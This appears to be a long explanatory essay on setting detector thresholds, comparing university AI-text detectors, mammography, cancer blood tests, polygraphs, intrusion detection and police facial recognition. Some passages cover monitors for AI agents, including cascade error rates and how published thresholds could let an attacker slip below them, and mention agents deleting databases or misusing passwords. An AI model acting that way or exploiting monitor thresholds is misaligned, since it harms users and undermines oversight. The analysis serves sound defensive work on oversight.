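The university can decide on the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, then catch as much AI text as it can within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, and Jabarian and Imas call the limit a policy cap. With a cap of 1%, the university would choose the setting with a 0.55% false positive rate, since the setting with a 1.04% rate is slightly over the cap.

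A cap on the false positive rate lets a buyer compare detectors whose scores mean different things. It can also show that a detector has no suitable threshold. For example, GPTZero could meet a 0.5% cap only by missing all the AI text.

A threshold that keeps the false positive rate within a cap on a test set will often exceed that cap in use. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and set a threshold for each that flagged at most 5% of its innocent items. The actual false positive rate was above 5% for about half of these thresholds.

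Their solution is to leave a safety margin. If the true false positive rate were exactly the cap α, the chance that a test on *n* innocent items would produce *r* or fewer false flags is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) α^*i* (1 − α)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *r*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The tester allows the largest *r* that keeps this chance below a chosen limit, usually 5%. For a cap of 1% and 1,000 human essays, *r* is 4. The university should therefore set the threshold so that it flags only 4 of the 1,000 essays, not 10. The method needs at least 299 human essays for a cap of 1% and about 30,000 for a cap of 0.01%, in line with the rule of three.

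A cap on the false positive rate does not depend on prevalence, so it suits a university that does not know how many students use AI. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with simulated scores. When guilty items rose from half to two-thirds of the total, the threshold that minimised total errors wrongly flagged 26% of innocent items instead of 16%. The capped threshold still wrongly flagged 5%. However, a cap does not limit the share of flags that are false.

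#### A floor on precision

A university that wants at least 90% of its flags to be correct has to use the 0.05% setting, where the precision is 95%. That precision is uncertain because it is based on a single false flag in the test. The actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.25%, which would lower the precision to about 80%.

A precision floor also applies only to the average across all flags. At the 1.04% setting, 63% of all flags are correct. But moving there from the 0.55% setting adds about 19 true flags and 48 false ones, so only 28% of the added flags are correct. Students who receive the added flags therefore face a much higher risk of a false accusation than flagged students overall.

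#### A review budget

If the university has staff to review 1,000 essays, it can flag the 1,000 with the highest scores. *Technical Note* (2011) calls a threshold that flags a fixed share of items "rate-fixed". This rule requires no estimate of costs, prevalence or error rates. Of the five settings, the loosest that produces no more than 1,000 flags is 4.76%, which produces 665.

A flag budget makes the detector less sensitive as the share of AI-written essays grows. If AI wrote 20% of the essays, only the 0.05% setting would produce fewer than 1,000 flags, and at that setting the detector would catch 49% of the AI essays instead of 99%.

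A related method sets the number of flags equal to the expected number of actual positives. The 0.55% setting comes close, with 208 flags for 200 AI essays. Its 54 false flags and 46 misses nearly cancel out, so the total is a good estimate of how many essays AI wrote. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* recommends the method for such estimates but not for diagnosing individuals, and it would also be unsuitable for accusing students.

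### Net benefit

Even people who can't name a cost ratio can often say how sure they would need to be before acting. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin built a method on this idea in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). If a doctor would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer but not below it, the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For a tool that flags items, the net benefit per item checked is

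net benefit = π*R* − (1 − π)*F* × *t* / (1 − *t*),

where *t* is the lowest probability of guilt at which a person would act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a trader's profit: true flags are the income, false flags are the expenditure, and *t* / (1 − *t*) is the exchange rate between them.

For the 10,000 essays and a *t* of 10%, the 1.04% setting has a net benefit of 173 − 102 / 9, or about 161, which is as good as catching 161 AI essays without any false flags. The settings on either side have net benefits of about 148 and 147. The threshold with the highest net benefit always minimises the total harm from errors, because *t* / (1 − *t*) is the harm of a false flag divided by the harm of a miss.

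A decision curve, which plots the net benefit of each option against *t*, shows which disagreements about *t* affect the choice of setting. For these essays, the 0.05% setting is best for any *t* between about 54% and 95%, so a lecturer who wants 60% certainty and one who wants 90% can agree on it. Someone who insists on 99% should not use this detector at all if AI wrote only 2% of the essays. Smits (2010) similarly argues in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that a decision often needs only a rough idea of which error is worse.

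The rules can give quite different settings, and they respond differently when AI use becomes more common.

| Rule | Setting if AI wrote 2% | Setting if AI wrote 20% |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of at most 1% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Precision of at least 90% | 0.05% | 1.04% |
| At most 1,000 flags | 4.76% | 0.05% |
| Highest net benefit, errors equally bad | 0.55% | 1.04% |
| Highest net benefit, a miss 9 times as bad | 1.04% | 4.76% |

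### Youden's index and default settings

Many studies choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. Jabarian and Imas used this method to show each detector at its best. Of the five settings, the 4.76% setting has the highest index, and its false flags outnumber the true ones by more than two to one.

The index gives the two error rates equal weight and ignores how many items each rate applies to. It reaches its maximum where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. Smits shows that this point minimises the expected harm from errors only if a miss is (1 − π) / π times as harmful as a false flag, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, one miss therefore counts as much as 999 false flags. Auto mode's first stage alone has an index of 84.9, compared with 82.6 for both stages, so choosing by the index would mean running only the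 first stage.

De Paula and colleagues applied both Youden's index and the cost-based method to COVID-19 antibody tests. In some cases, the cost-based threshold cut the estimated cost of errors by 63%. Youden's index can still be reasonable when a flag leads only to a cheap further check, as in Smits's example of a screening test that sends people to a doctor.

The index is also unstable for very good detectors. Pangram's best threshold by this measure was 0.002 for restaurant reviews but 1.0 for novels. When human and AI scores hardly overlap, many thresholds do almost equally well, and one or two passages can determine which is best.

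A default threshold of 0.5 minimises the total number of errors if the scores are accurate probabilities for the buyer's own population. If a false flag and a miss have different costs, the threshold should be the cost of a false flag divided by the sum of the two costs. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) compares this rule with the default. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* (Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner, 2007) notes that statistical software sets the likelihood-ratio cut-off to 1 unless the user supplies costs and a prevalence.

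A vendor can't know how common AI text is at a particular university or what happens to students there after a flag, so even a carefully chosen default threshold may not suit that university. A buyer should therefore ask for recall and false positive rates at several thresholds.

### When scores must be calibrated

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual share of guilty items. For example, AI should have written 20% of the essays that score 0.2. Setting a threshold by a cap or a review budget requires only a score that ranks the essays well, whether or not it is calibrated. The net benefit calculation for the five settings didn't require calibrated scores either, since it used measured error rates.

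Calibration matters when someone reads an individual score as a probability. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg give the example of a cancer model whose predictions are all divided by 10. The area under the ROC curve stays the same, because the model still ranks the patients in the same order. But a doctor would tell a man with a 40% risk that his risk was 4%, and the man might refuse a biopsy he needed.

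Calibration also depends on the prevalence of AI text. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half AI text, and it gives an essay a score of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1 that AI wrote it. At a university where AI wrote 2% of essays, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of even, so the odds for this essay fall to 19 to 49. The probability that AI wrote it is then 28%, and a professor who read the score as a 95% probability would be far too confident.

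A university can recalibrate the scores by fitting a curve to essays whose authorship it knows, then adjusting for how common AI writing is among its own submissions. This is difficult at the low probabilities where a threshold based on the consequences of each kind of error may fall. Among 500 essays with a true probability of 2%, only about 10 are AI-written, and someone has to find out which. Measuring the error rates at a few thresholds is usually easier.

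### Separate thresholds for different groups

A single threshold can produce very different false positive rates in different groups. In an invented example, a detector flags 1% of human essays by native English speakers and 3.4% of those by language learners, and catches 75% of the AI essays submitted by either group. If scores follow normal curves with the same spread, and learners' human essays score somewhat higher on average, a higher threshold for learners can lower their false positive rate to 1%. But it also reduces the share of AI essays caught in that group from 75% to 57%.

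This change helps honest learners but also makes learners who use AI more likely to go undetected. The university must also know which group each student belongs to, and some students may falsely claim to be learners to get the more lenient check. It needs a separate test for each group, with at least 299 human essays from each to support a cap of 1%. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) develops methods for meeting an error cap and a fairness requirement together.

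Minimising the total harm from errors can lead to the opposite policy. If AI use is more common in one group, this rule sets a lower threshold for that group, which raises the false positive rate for its honest members. In the admissions study, GPTZero flagged a much larger share of international applicants than of domestic ones, so a university that set its thresholds by prevalence would hold honest international applicants to a stricter standard because of what other applicants did. Applying the same cap on the false positive rate to both groups avoids this but produces more errors overall.

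Thresholds that vary by type of text or task raise fewer objections. A detector could use a higher threshold for poems than for academic essays, because poems produce more false positives. An agent monitor could use a lower threshold for actions on production systems, where missed threats do more harm. A monitor that minimised the total harm from errors could therefore block safe actions more often in high-risk settings. Auto mode did so in the stress test, but that by itself does not prove that its threshold was wrong.

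### When different people bear the costs

The cost-minimising rule adds up harms as if they all fell on one person, as they often do in medicine. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and he would suffer from either error himself.

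False flags from AI detectors harm honest students, while the benefits of catching more AI essays go to other students, employers and the university. One can reasonably object that no number of caught cheats compensates a wrongly expelled student.

The usual reply is that every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false flag, even if nobody states it. If AI wrote 2% of the essays, choosing the 4.76% setting makes sense only if a miss is between 14 and about 250 times as bad as a false flag. Few universities would defend that ratio if a flag meant a disciplinary charge, so working it out is a useful check even for someone who rejects adding up the harms. This doesn't answer the moral objection, though, because the implied ratio may still be unfair.

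A cap on the false positive rate answers more of the objection, because it limits the risk to honest students before anyone considers the benefits to others. The university can then minimise overall harm within that limit. However, the cap limits only the average risk across students. Choosing 1% instead of 0.1% also means accepting up to nine more false flags per 1,000 honest essays to catch more AI text.

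A milder response to a flag, such as a conversation about the essay, can reduce the conflict more than changing the threshold, and it makes a lower threshold easier to justify.

For AI agents, the user who has to wait after a false block is often the one who would lose files after a miss, so it makes more sense to weigh both harms on a single scale. This works less well when an agent could leak customers' data, because those customers would suffer much of the harm from a miss, while the user and the AI company choose the threshold.

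## How medicine and security set their thresholds

Doctors, security agencies and police forces were choosing thresholds for mass screening long before AI detectors existed. In American breast screening, about 22 women receive a false alarm for each cancer found. In London's facial recognition programme, police count about one false alert for every 170 correct ones. These ratios differ partly because of the tests and partly because of what happens to people after they are flagged.

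### Mammography

In a mammography programme, women without symptoms have breast X-rays at regular intervals. Radiologists read the images and call back any woman whose images look suspicious. She has more imaging and, if that doesn't clear her, a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of tissue. Programmes refer to the share of women they call back as the recall rate, but "call-back rate" is clearer because recall also means the share of cancers that a test catches.

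Radiologists judge when to call a woman back, but screening programmes influence that threshold by setting targets. European guidelines allow a call-back rate of up to 7% at a woman's first screening and 5% at later ones. The American College of Radiology accepts 5% to 12%.

The table compares three countries. The Swedish figures, from *Augmentation or erosion?*, describe women who had standard reading in the MASAI trial. The German figures come from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, and the American figures come from Constance Lehman and colleagues' 2017 study of 1.7 million examinations.

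| | Call-backs per 1,000 women | Cancers found per 1,000 women | False call-backs per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 20 | 5.1 | 3 |
| Germany | 38 | 5.7 | 6 |
| United States | 116 | 5.1 | 22 |

American radiologists call back almost six times as many women as Swedish ones and find the same number of cancers per 1,000. Some of the extra call-backs may still find cancers that a Swedish radiologist would have missed. Many American women attend every year and Swedish women every 18 to 24 months, so fewer new cancers have had time to grow between American screenings. The published miss rates don't show whether this happens, because the American study counted cancers that appeared within one year of a clear result and the Swedish trial counted those that appeared within two.

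How programmes read the images probably explains much of the difference. In Sweden and Germany two radiologists read each examination, and a consensus conference can settle disagreements before anyone contacts the woman. In the United States one radiologist usually decides alone, and may fear a lawsuit over a missed cancer more than a complaint about a false alarm.

### How often to screen

The interval between screenings affects the number of false positives as much as the threshold does. Thao-Quyen Ho and colleagues estimated in 2022 that 56% of American women who have a digital mammogram every year for ten years will get at least one false call-back, compared with 38% of those who have one every two years. They also estimated that about 12% of women screened every year and 7% of those screened every two years will be told to have a biopsy that finds no cancer.

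Lehman and colleagues found a false positive rate of 11.1% per screening mammogram. If errors were independent, 69% of women would have at least one false positive over ten yearly screenings, and 44% would over five. The real figures are lower, so some women must get false positives repeatedly, as some students get repeated false flags. Dense breast tissue, for example, makes a woman's mammogram harder to read every time.

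Britain invites women for breast screening only every three years, from age 50 to 71, so a woman has three or four chances of a false call-back in a decade. The long interval also gives a cancer more time to grow before anyone looks for it. A university could similarly check two of a student's essays each year instead of all of them, which would reduce the number of false flags without changing the detector's threshold. These checks would probably miss a student who used AI once, though one who used it on every essay would still run a high risk of detection.

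### What the MASAI trial measured

The MASAI trial tested whether AI could help radiologists read mammograms. Its software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. Radiologists still decided whom to call back.

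In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard reading. Radiologists called back 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes a later, larger analysis in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and AI cut their reading workload by 44%.

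Lowering the threshold would also have found more cancers, but it would normally have raised the false positive rate. That rate stayed the same here, which suggests that the AI improved the test itself and did not just make radiologists more willing to recall women.

Some small cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that a programme does more good. The last analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, either because screening missed them or because they grew quickly afterwards. The AI group had 12% fewer. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was not appreciably worse. The share of cancers that screening caught was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

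An expert panel took these results as confirmation that AI-supported reading has a place in breast screening. The trial did not test whether AI-supported reading saves lives, which would take many more years.

Few AI detectors have had a comparable test. A university could randomly assign courses to use a detector or not, then compare how much students learn, how many face hearings and how many misconduct findings are overturned on appeal. That would show whether using the detector does any good, which its error rates alone cannot show.

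Software updates can also change which patients a fixed medical threshold flags. A newer version of the AI model gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening. The older version, which MASAI used, gave it to 87.1%. A programme that kept its rule of having two readers for every scan scored 10 would therefore have changed which women got a second reader just by installing the update.

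### Multi-cancer blood tests

GRAIL's Galleri test looks for traces of many kinds of cancer in DNA fragments in the blood. Its designers fixed the false positive rate in advance at about 0.5% and accepted the recall that came with it. A low rate matters because a positive result leads to scans and sometimes invasive procedures in a person who feels well, and the test may point to the wrong organ. The test's false positives also add to those from existing screening for breast, bowel and other cancers.

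In October 2025 GRAIL reported results from PATHFINDER 2, a study of its Galleri cancer blood test in North American adults aged 50 and over. Of 23,161 people with a year of follow-up, 216 tested positive, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 133 of them. The test's precision was 62%, far higher than mammography's, and its false positive rate was 0.4%. At a false positive rate of 5%, about 1,140 people without cancer would have needed investigation instead of 83.

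The strict threshold also caused the test to miss about 60% of the cancers that appeared within the year. The test is meant to find cancer early, but in an earlier validation study it detected only 17% of cancers at stage I, compared with 90% at stage IV, when they have spread to distant parts of the body.

In the NHS-Galleri trial, researchers randomly assigned about 142,000 adults in England to standard screening alone or with three annual Galleri tests, to see whether the tests would reduce the number of advanced cancers. According to LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026), the rate of stage III and IV diagnoses across 12 kinds of cancer was 1.03 times as high with the tests as without them, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 1.14. This interval makes a reduction of more than about 8% unlikely.

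The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (2026) also reports fewer stage IV cancers. University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers* gives the reduction as more than 20%. Stage IV diagnoses can fall even if the combined number of stage III and IV diagnoses does not. Suppose that, without screening, 100 people would be diagnosed at stage III and 100 at stage IV. If the test catches 20 of the stage IV group at stage III instead, stage IV diagnoses fall by 20%, but the total for both stages remains 200.

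Those 20 people might live longer, since treatment often works better at stage III. But the researchers chose the combined total as their main measure before the trial began, and a favourable result on a secondary measure is weaker evidence. Whether the test prevents deaths is still unknown.

In 2024 the NHS postponed a planned pilot of the test in a million people until it could see the final results. The pilot would have looked like an easy decision if the NHS had considered only precision. A company that runs an agent monitor could make the mistake of looking only at whether its flags are correct. If the monitor correctly identifies every deleted database, but only an hour after the deletion, its precision is perfect even though it flags the deletions too late to prevent them.

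### The polygraph and the ten spies

A polygraph records physical responses, such as heart rate, that an examiner uses to infer whether a person is lying when answering questions. After the US Department of Energy began testing employees at its nuclear weapons laboratories, a National Research Council committee reviewed the evidence. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), its report, considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that includes 10 spies. It assumes a test with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, which is better than the committee expected of real polygraph screening.

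The first two rows of the table show the report's two thresholds. The last row shows what would happen if the examiner passed everyone.

| Threshold | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 16% | 0.5% | 84.0% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 | 0.4% | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| Pass everyone | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0% | – | 99.9% |

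The sensitive threshold flags 200 loyal employees for each spy it catches. The strict one misses 8 of the 10 spies, who stay in their jobs with clean results that may make their colleagues less watchful. The sensitive threshold catches six more spies than the strict one and flags 1,559 more loyal employees, or 260 for each additional spy.

The strict polygraph and the Galleri blood test have almost the same false positive rate, about 0.4%, but the polygraph's precision is only 5%, compared with 62% for Galleri. Galleri's precision is higher because it has twice the recall and because cancer was about 14 times as common in PATHFINDER 2 as spies are in the polygraph example.

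A test with precision this low can still be useful if a better one can follow it. The committee noted that when medicine screens for a rare condition, it has either a far more accurate first test or a more accurate follow-up. The polygraph had neither. An investigator could look into 1,606 people, but a loyal employee can't prove that they have no secret, and a competent spy would also pass a background check. The committee concluded that the department should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees. If the department used it at all, a failed test should lead to a detailed investigation and never directly to a decision about someone's job.

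The committee did accept that polygraph screening might deter spying or prompt confessions. Those benefits depend on employees believing in the test, whether or not it works. University detectors may deter some students in the same way, but a university that encourages people to overestimate its detector will find it harder to persuade staff to treat flags with caution.

The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes how the department later narrowed its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006 and 2007. It also discusses whether the new programme covers only the most sensitive positions.

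Testing fewer people helps most if the guilty are concentrated among those tested. Suppose all 10 spies in the example held the 1,000 most sensitive jobs. Testing only those people at the sensitive threshold would still catch 8 spies but would flag about 158 loyal employees instead of 1,598. Precision would rise from 0.5% to 4.8%, though 19 of every 20 flagged employees would still be innocent. An AI company can similarly reserve its most sensitive monitor for agents that can reach production systems or customers' data.

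### Alarms in a computer network

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson calculated how accurate a computer intrusion detector must be. His example is a small network that produces a million log records a day. Two attacks a day leave ten records each, so 20 of the million records are evidence of an attack, a prevalence of 0.002%.

With a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would raise 14 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. Axelsson showed that the detector needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 before most alarms are correct. At that rate, it would raise about 10 false alarms a day, and 58% of its alarms would be correct. Perfect recall would increase that share only to 67%. The false positive rate therefore limits the detector's usefulness much more than its recall does.

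The prevalence is close to the 1 in 100,000 assumed earlier for serious misbehaviour by AI agents, and the conclusion is the same. But Axelsson's example also suggests a way out, because each attack leaves several records. If a detector catches only 20% of attack records and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

An operator can therefore use a much stricter threshold for single records than for whole attacks. If the stricter threshold cut the false positive rate to 1 in a million, the operator would get about four correct alarms and one false alarm a day, and would still catch most attacks.

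Agent monitors can benefit in the same way when misbehaviour takes many steps, such as searching for a password, copying it and using it, but not when one command does all the damage. A monitor may also miss several steps of a task for the same reason, in which case ten chances to catch the misbehaviour are little better than one.

Axelsson's paper was a calculation about a hypothetical network, so it led to no single decision comparable to the cut in polygraph testing that followed the committee's report. Security teams now commonly group related alarms into one incident before an analyst looks at them, so fewer false alarms reach a person.

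### Police facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, mostly of people wanted by the police or the courts. When the similarity score reaches a threshold, the system alerts nearby officers, who compare the image with the person and decide whether to stop them.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every London deployment of live facial recognition from 6 January to 16 October 2026, with the threshold, the size of the watchlist and the number of false alerts. The threshold was always 0.64. The entries total about 4.6 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 1,500 arrests. Police confirmed 17 alerts as false, or about 1 for every 270,000 faces.

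About 99% of the alerts were therefore correct, even though only about 1 in 1,600 faces produced a correct alert. The people sought were roughly as rare as the spies in the polygraph example. Low prevalence makes high precision difficult, but a test with a low enough false positive rate can still achieve it.

The police list about 50 further alerts as true but unconfirmed, presumably because nobody stopped the person. Even if all of those were wrong, about 98% of alerts would still be correct. "Correct" means only that the person was on the watchlist, and about half of the alerts led to an arrest.

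#### Why 0.64

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports tests of facial recognition software that the National Physical Laboratory ran for the police. Volunteers walked through the crowd at real deployments, and the laboratory later ran the video against test watchlists. At the default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of volunteers on the list. With a list of 10,000 images, it falsely matched about 1 in 6,000 people who were not on it. With 1,000 images, the rate was 1 in 60,000, because each face had a tenth as many chances to match. At a threshold of 0.64, there were no false matches.

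London's watchlists now hold about 18,000 images. If false matches rise in proportion to the length of the list, a threshold of 0.6 would give a false-match rate of about 1 in 3,300. There would be about 1,400 false alerts among 4.6 million faces instead of 17, and a third of all alerts would be wrong.

The threshold also affects who receives the false alerts. Mansfield found that significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or white volunteers had false matches at thresholds of 0.58 and below. At 0.6 and above, there were too few errors to show a significant difference.

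False alerts from live use suggest that a racial difference may remain. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged between September 2024 and September 2025 were Black. The Metropolitan Police said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. But if error rates were equal, eight or more out of ten would be unlikely unless close to half of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. About 13% of Londoners are Black, although the share will be higher in some of the places where police use the cameras. "Not significant" therefore seems too reassuring, although the imbalance is a weaker objection than it would be at a lower threshold, because the total number of false alerts is tiny.

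A higher threshold also lets more wanted people pass unnoticed, and deployment records do not show how many. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* says a force can measure recall only by adding known people, such as its own staff, to a test watchlist and having them walk past the camera. It warns forces not to focus too much on recall, because doing so could produce an unmanageable number of false alerts.

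The same guidance suggests a false alert rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in most situations. That limit is far too loose for London, where it would have allowed 4,600 false alerts in the first nine and a half months of 2026, so most alerts could have been wrong. A limit on the false positive rate has to depend on how rare the people being sought are.

In 2024, no law set the threshold for police use of live facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reported that year that South Wales Police usually used 0.62. The Metropolitan Police's director of the technology suggested that police might lower the threshold in an emergency such as a continuing terrorist attack. This agrees with the cost-minimising rule, since a miss would then be much more harmful than a false stop. Because the threshold can change, a force should publish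 the one it used each time.

#### The same threshold in two places

Two trials in London show how much the choice of location matters. In Croydon, police fixed cameras to lampposts in a crime hotspot from October 2025 to March 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports 173 arrests. In the other trial, British Transport Police put cameras in major stations and used the same threshold of 0.64, but its *Frequently asked questions* says the watchlist covered only people of interest to that force.

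| | Croydon | Railway stations |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | more than 470,000 | more than 500,000 |
| False alerts | 1 | 1 |
| Arrests from alerts | 173 | 0 |

*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports the railway figures and puts the trial's cost at £320,000. The two false positive rates are nearly equal and extremely low. The railway trial led to no arrests because too few people on its short watchlist walked past the cameras, or because the system missed those who did. A lower false positive rate would not have fixed either problem.

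Reducing crime matters more to the public than making arrests. The police report that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, but without a similar area for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the police have not released the full evaluation.

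The campaign group Big Brother Watch argues that scanning millions of people who are not suspects is itself a harm, which a lower false positive rate would not remove. It went to court with Shaun Thompson, who was stopped after a camera wrongly identified him in February 2024 and described the experience as intimidating. The police have since won a judicial review, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, and are expanding the programme.

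#### What publication makes possible

A published threshold is of little use by itself, because 0.64 is just a point on one product's scale. Readers who also have Mansfield's tests of the same product and the count of false alerts at each deployment can check whether the system performs as the police say. They can also catch clerical errors, such as a false alert rate for a deployment in Uxbridge that is too low by a factor of 100.

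OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, gives neither the monitor's thresholds nor its false positive rate. A company has reason to keep exact thresholds secret, since an attacker could use them to stay just below the limit, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of flags, the share that reviewers found to be false or the number of sessions checked.

### When not to screen

In 1968 the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, by Max Wilson and Gunnar Jungner. It sets out ten criteria for deciding whether to screen at all, and health services still use versions of them. Only two concern the test, which should be suitable and acceptable to the population. The others include whether the condition is an important problem, whether doctors understand how it develops and agree on whom to treat, whether an accepted treatment and facilities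 for diagnosis exist, and whether the cost is reasonable.

South Korea's experience with thyroid cancer shows that a programme with a good test can still do harm if it fails on the other criteria. Doctors there began offering cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid alongside the national cancer screening programme. Hyeong Sik Ahn and colleagues reported in 2014 that thyroid cancer was diagnosed 15 times as often in 2011 as in 1993, but deaths from the disease had not fallen. Most of the diagnoses were not false positives, because the patients did have cancer, but the cancers were mostly small ones that would never have harmed them. Surgery left many patients on medication for life.

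An AI detector can create the same problem when its flags are correct but unimportant. If a university permits students to use AI for grammar, a correct flag on an essay that AI lightly edited may still lead to a pointless investigation. Even if all of OpenAI's flags for minor problems in Astra's tasks were correct, reviewing them could leave too little time for the serious cases.

University detectors do badly on several of Wilson and Jungner's criteria for screening. One criterion is adequate facilities for diagnosis, which for a university means being able to investigate a flag. Washington State University fell short here, and many of its cases failed for lack of other evidence. Another is an agreed policy on whom to treat, but many universities have no clear rule on how much AI editing counts as misconduct. A more accurate detector would solve neither problem. Until a university can investigate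 its flags, it would do better to change the assessment or to check only cases where a teacher already has another reason for concern.

Agent monitors meet the criteria more easily, because pausing a session causes little disruption and the session's record helps reviewers check whether the flag was correct. A company can therefore justify running one at far lower precision than a disciplinary process would need.

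### Where the comparison fails

Tumours do not try to avoid detection. A radiologist who publishes the exact signs of cancer does not cause cancers to hide them, so an error rate from a careful trial can remain valid for years. A student can run an essay through several detectors before handing it in, and a polygraph subject can practise. The National Research Council warned that such countermeasures would be most serious for spies with the strongest motives and the most resources, who are also the people the test most needs to catch. (A later section covers evasion of AI detectors and monitors.)

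A detector can change how many students cheat, whereas screening doesn't change the number of new cancers in the short term. If the detector deters cheating, AI-written essays become rarer and a larger share of the flags are false. A university that saw more of its accusations fail might think its detector had got worse, when it had actually reduced cheating.

The most important difference is that medicine and security can often check whether a flag was correct. A biopsy usually settles whether a woman has breast cancer, and an identity check can show within minutes whether police have stopped the wrong person. These quick, reliable answers make false positives much less harmful and let a programme measure its precision from its ordinary work. A university often has no such check for an essay, so an honest student whose essay is flagged is in much the same position as the loyal employee who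 fails a polygraph.

A university should not copy mammography's threshold. American radiologists can accept 22 false call-backs for each cancer because further tests clear nearly all of those women. If a university flagged 22 honest students for each one who used AI, it would have no reliable way to clear them. A university would therefore need a threshold closer to those of the blood test or the London police, unless it treated a flag only as a reason to offer help.

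Agent monitors fall between these cases. The record normally shows what an agent did, but not always whether the user had allowed it. A company can reduce disputes about permission by having users state more clearly what they allow, but a university has no test comparable to a biopsy for essays it has already received.

Even medicine's final checks depend on people, who make mistakes. Experiments on baggage screening have also found that people tend to overlook targets they seldom see.

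## Second-stage checks and human reviewers

Breast screening can tolerate many false call-backs because further tests clear most of the women called back. Companies and universities can also use a second check, in an arrangement called a cascade: a cheap check runs on everything, and a more expensive model or a person checks whatever it flags. How much the second check helps depends largely on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

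### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose nothing happens to an item unless both stages flag it. The cascade's error rates are then

*F* = *F*₁ × *F*₂|₁ and *R* = *R*₁ × *R*₂|₁,

where *F*₁ and *R*₁ are the first stage's false positive rate and recall, and *F*₂|₁ and *R*₂|₁ are the second stage's rates on the items that the first stage flagged.

Multiplying the false positive rates of stages tested separately gives the cascade's rate only if their errors are independent, though people often multiply them regardless. Suppose the first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of innocent items and the second wrongly flags 1% when tested on all of them. If their errors are independent, the cascade wrongly flags 0.085%. If the second stage wrongly flags only items that the first also wrongly flags, the cascade wrongly flags 1%, and the first stage has removed none of the second stage's false flags.

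Requiring both stages to agree can lower recall but cannot raise it, because the second stage checks only what the first one flagged. Designers therefore usually set a low threshold for the first stage and accept many false flags from it.

Claude Code's auto mode works this way. The table applies auto mode's published error rates to a million actions, assuming 1 in 1,000 is dangerous.

| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions | Share dangerous |
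|---|---|---|---|
| All actions checked | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| First stage flags | 934 | 84,915 | 1.1% |
| Both stages flag | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |

The second stage keeps 89% of the first stage's true flags and about 5% of its false ones, so its flags have a likelihood ratio of about 19. The first stage's flags have a ratio of 11, so a flag from both stages multiplies the odds of danger by about 208.

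Both stages give the same record to the same model, so the second can reuse most of the first one's processing, which saves money. However, the second stage has no new facts. If the record doesn't show whether the user meant local or remote branches, neither stage can determine this. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to reduce mistakes about what users had approved, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

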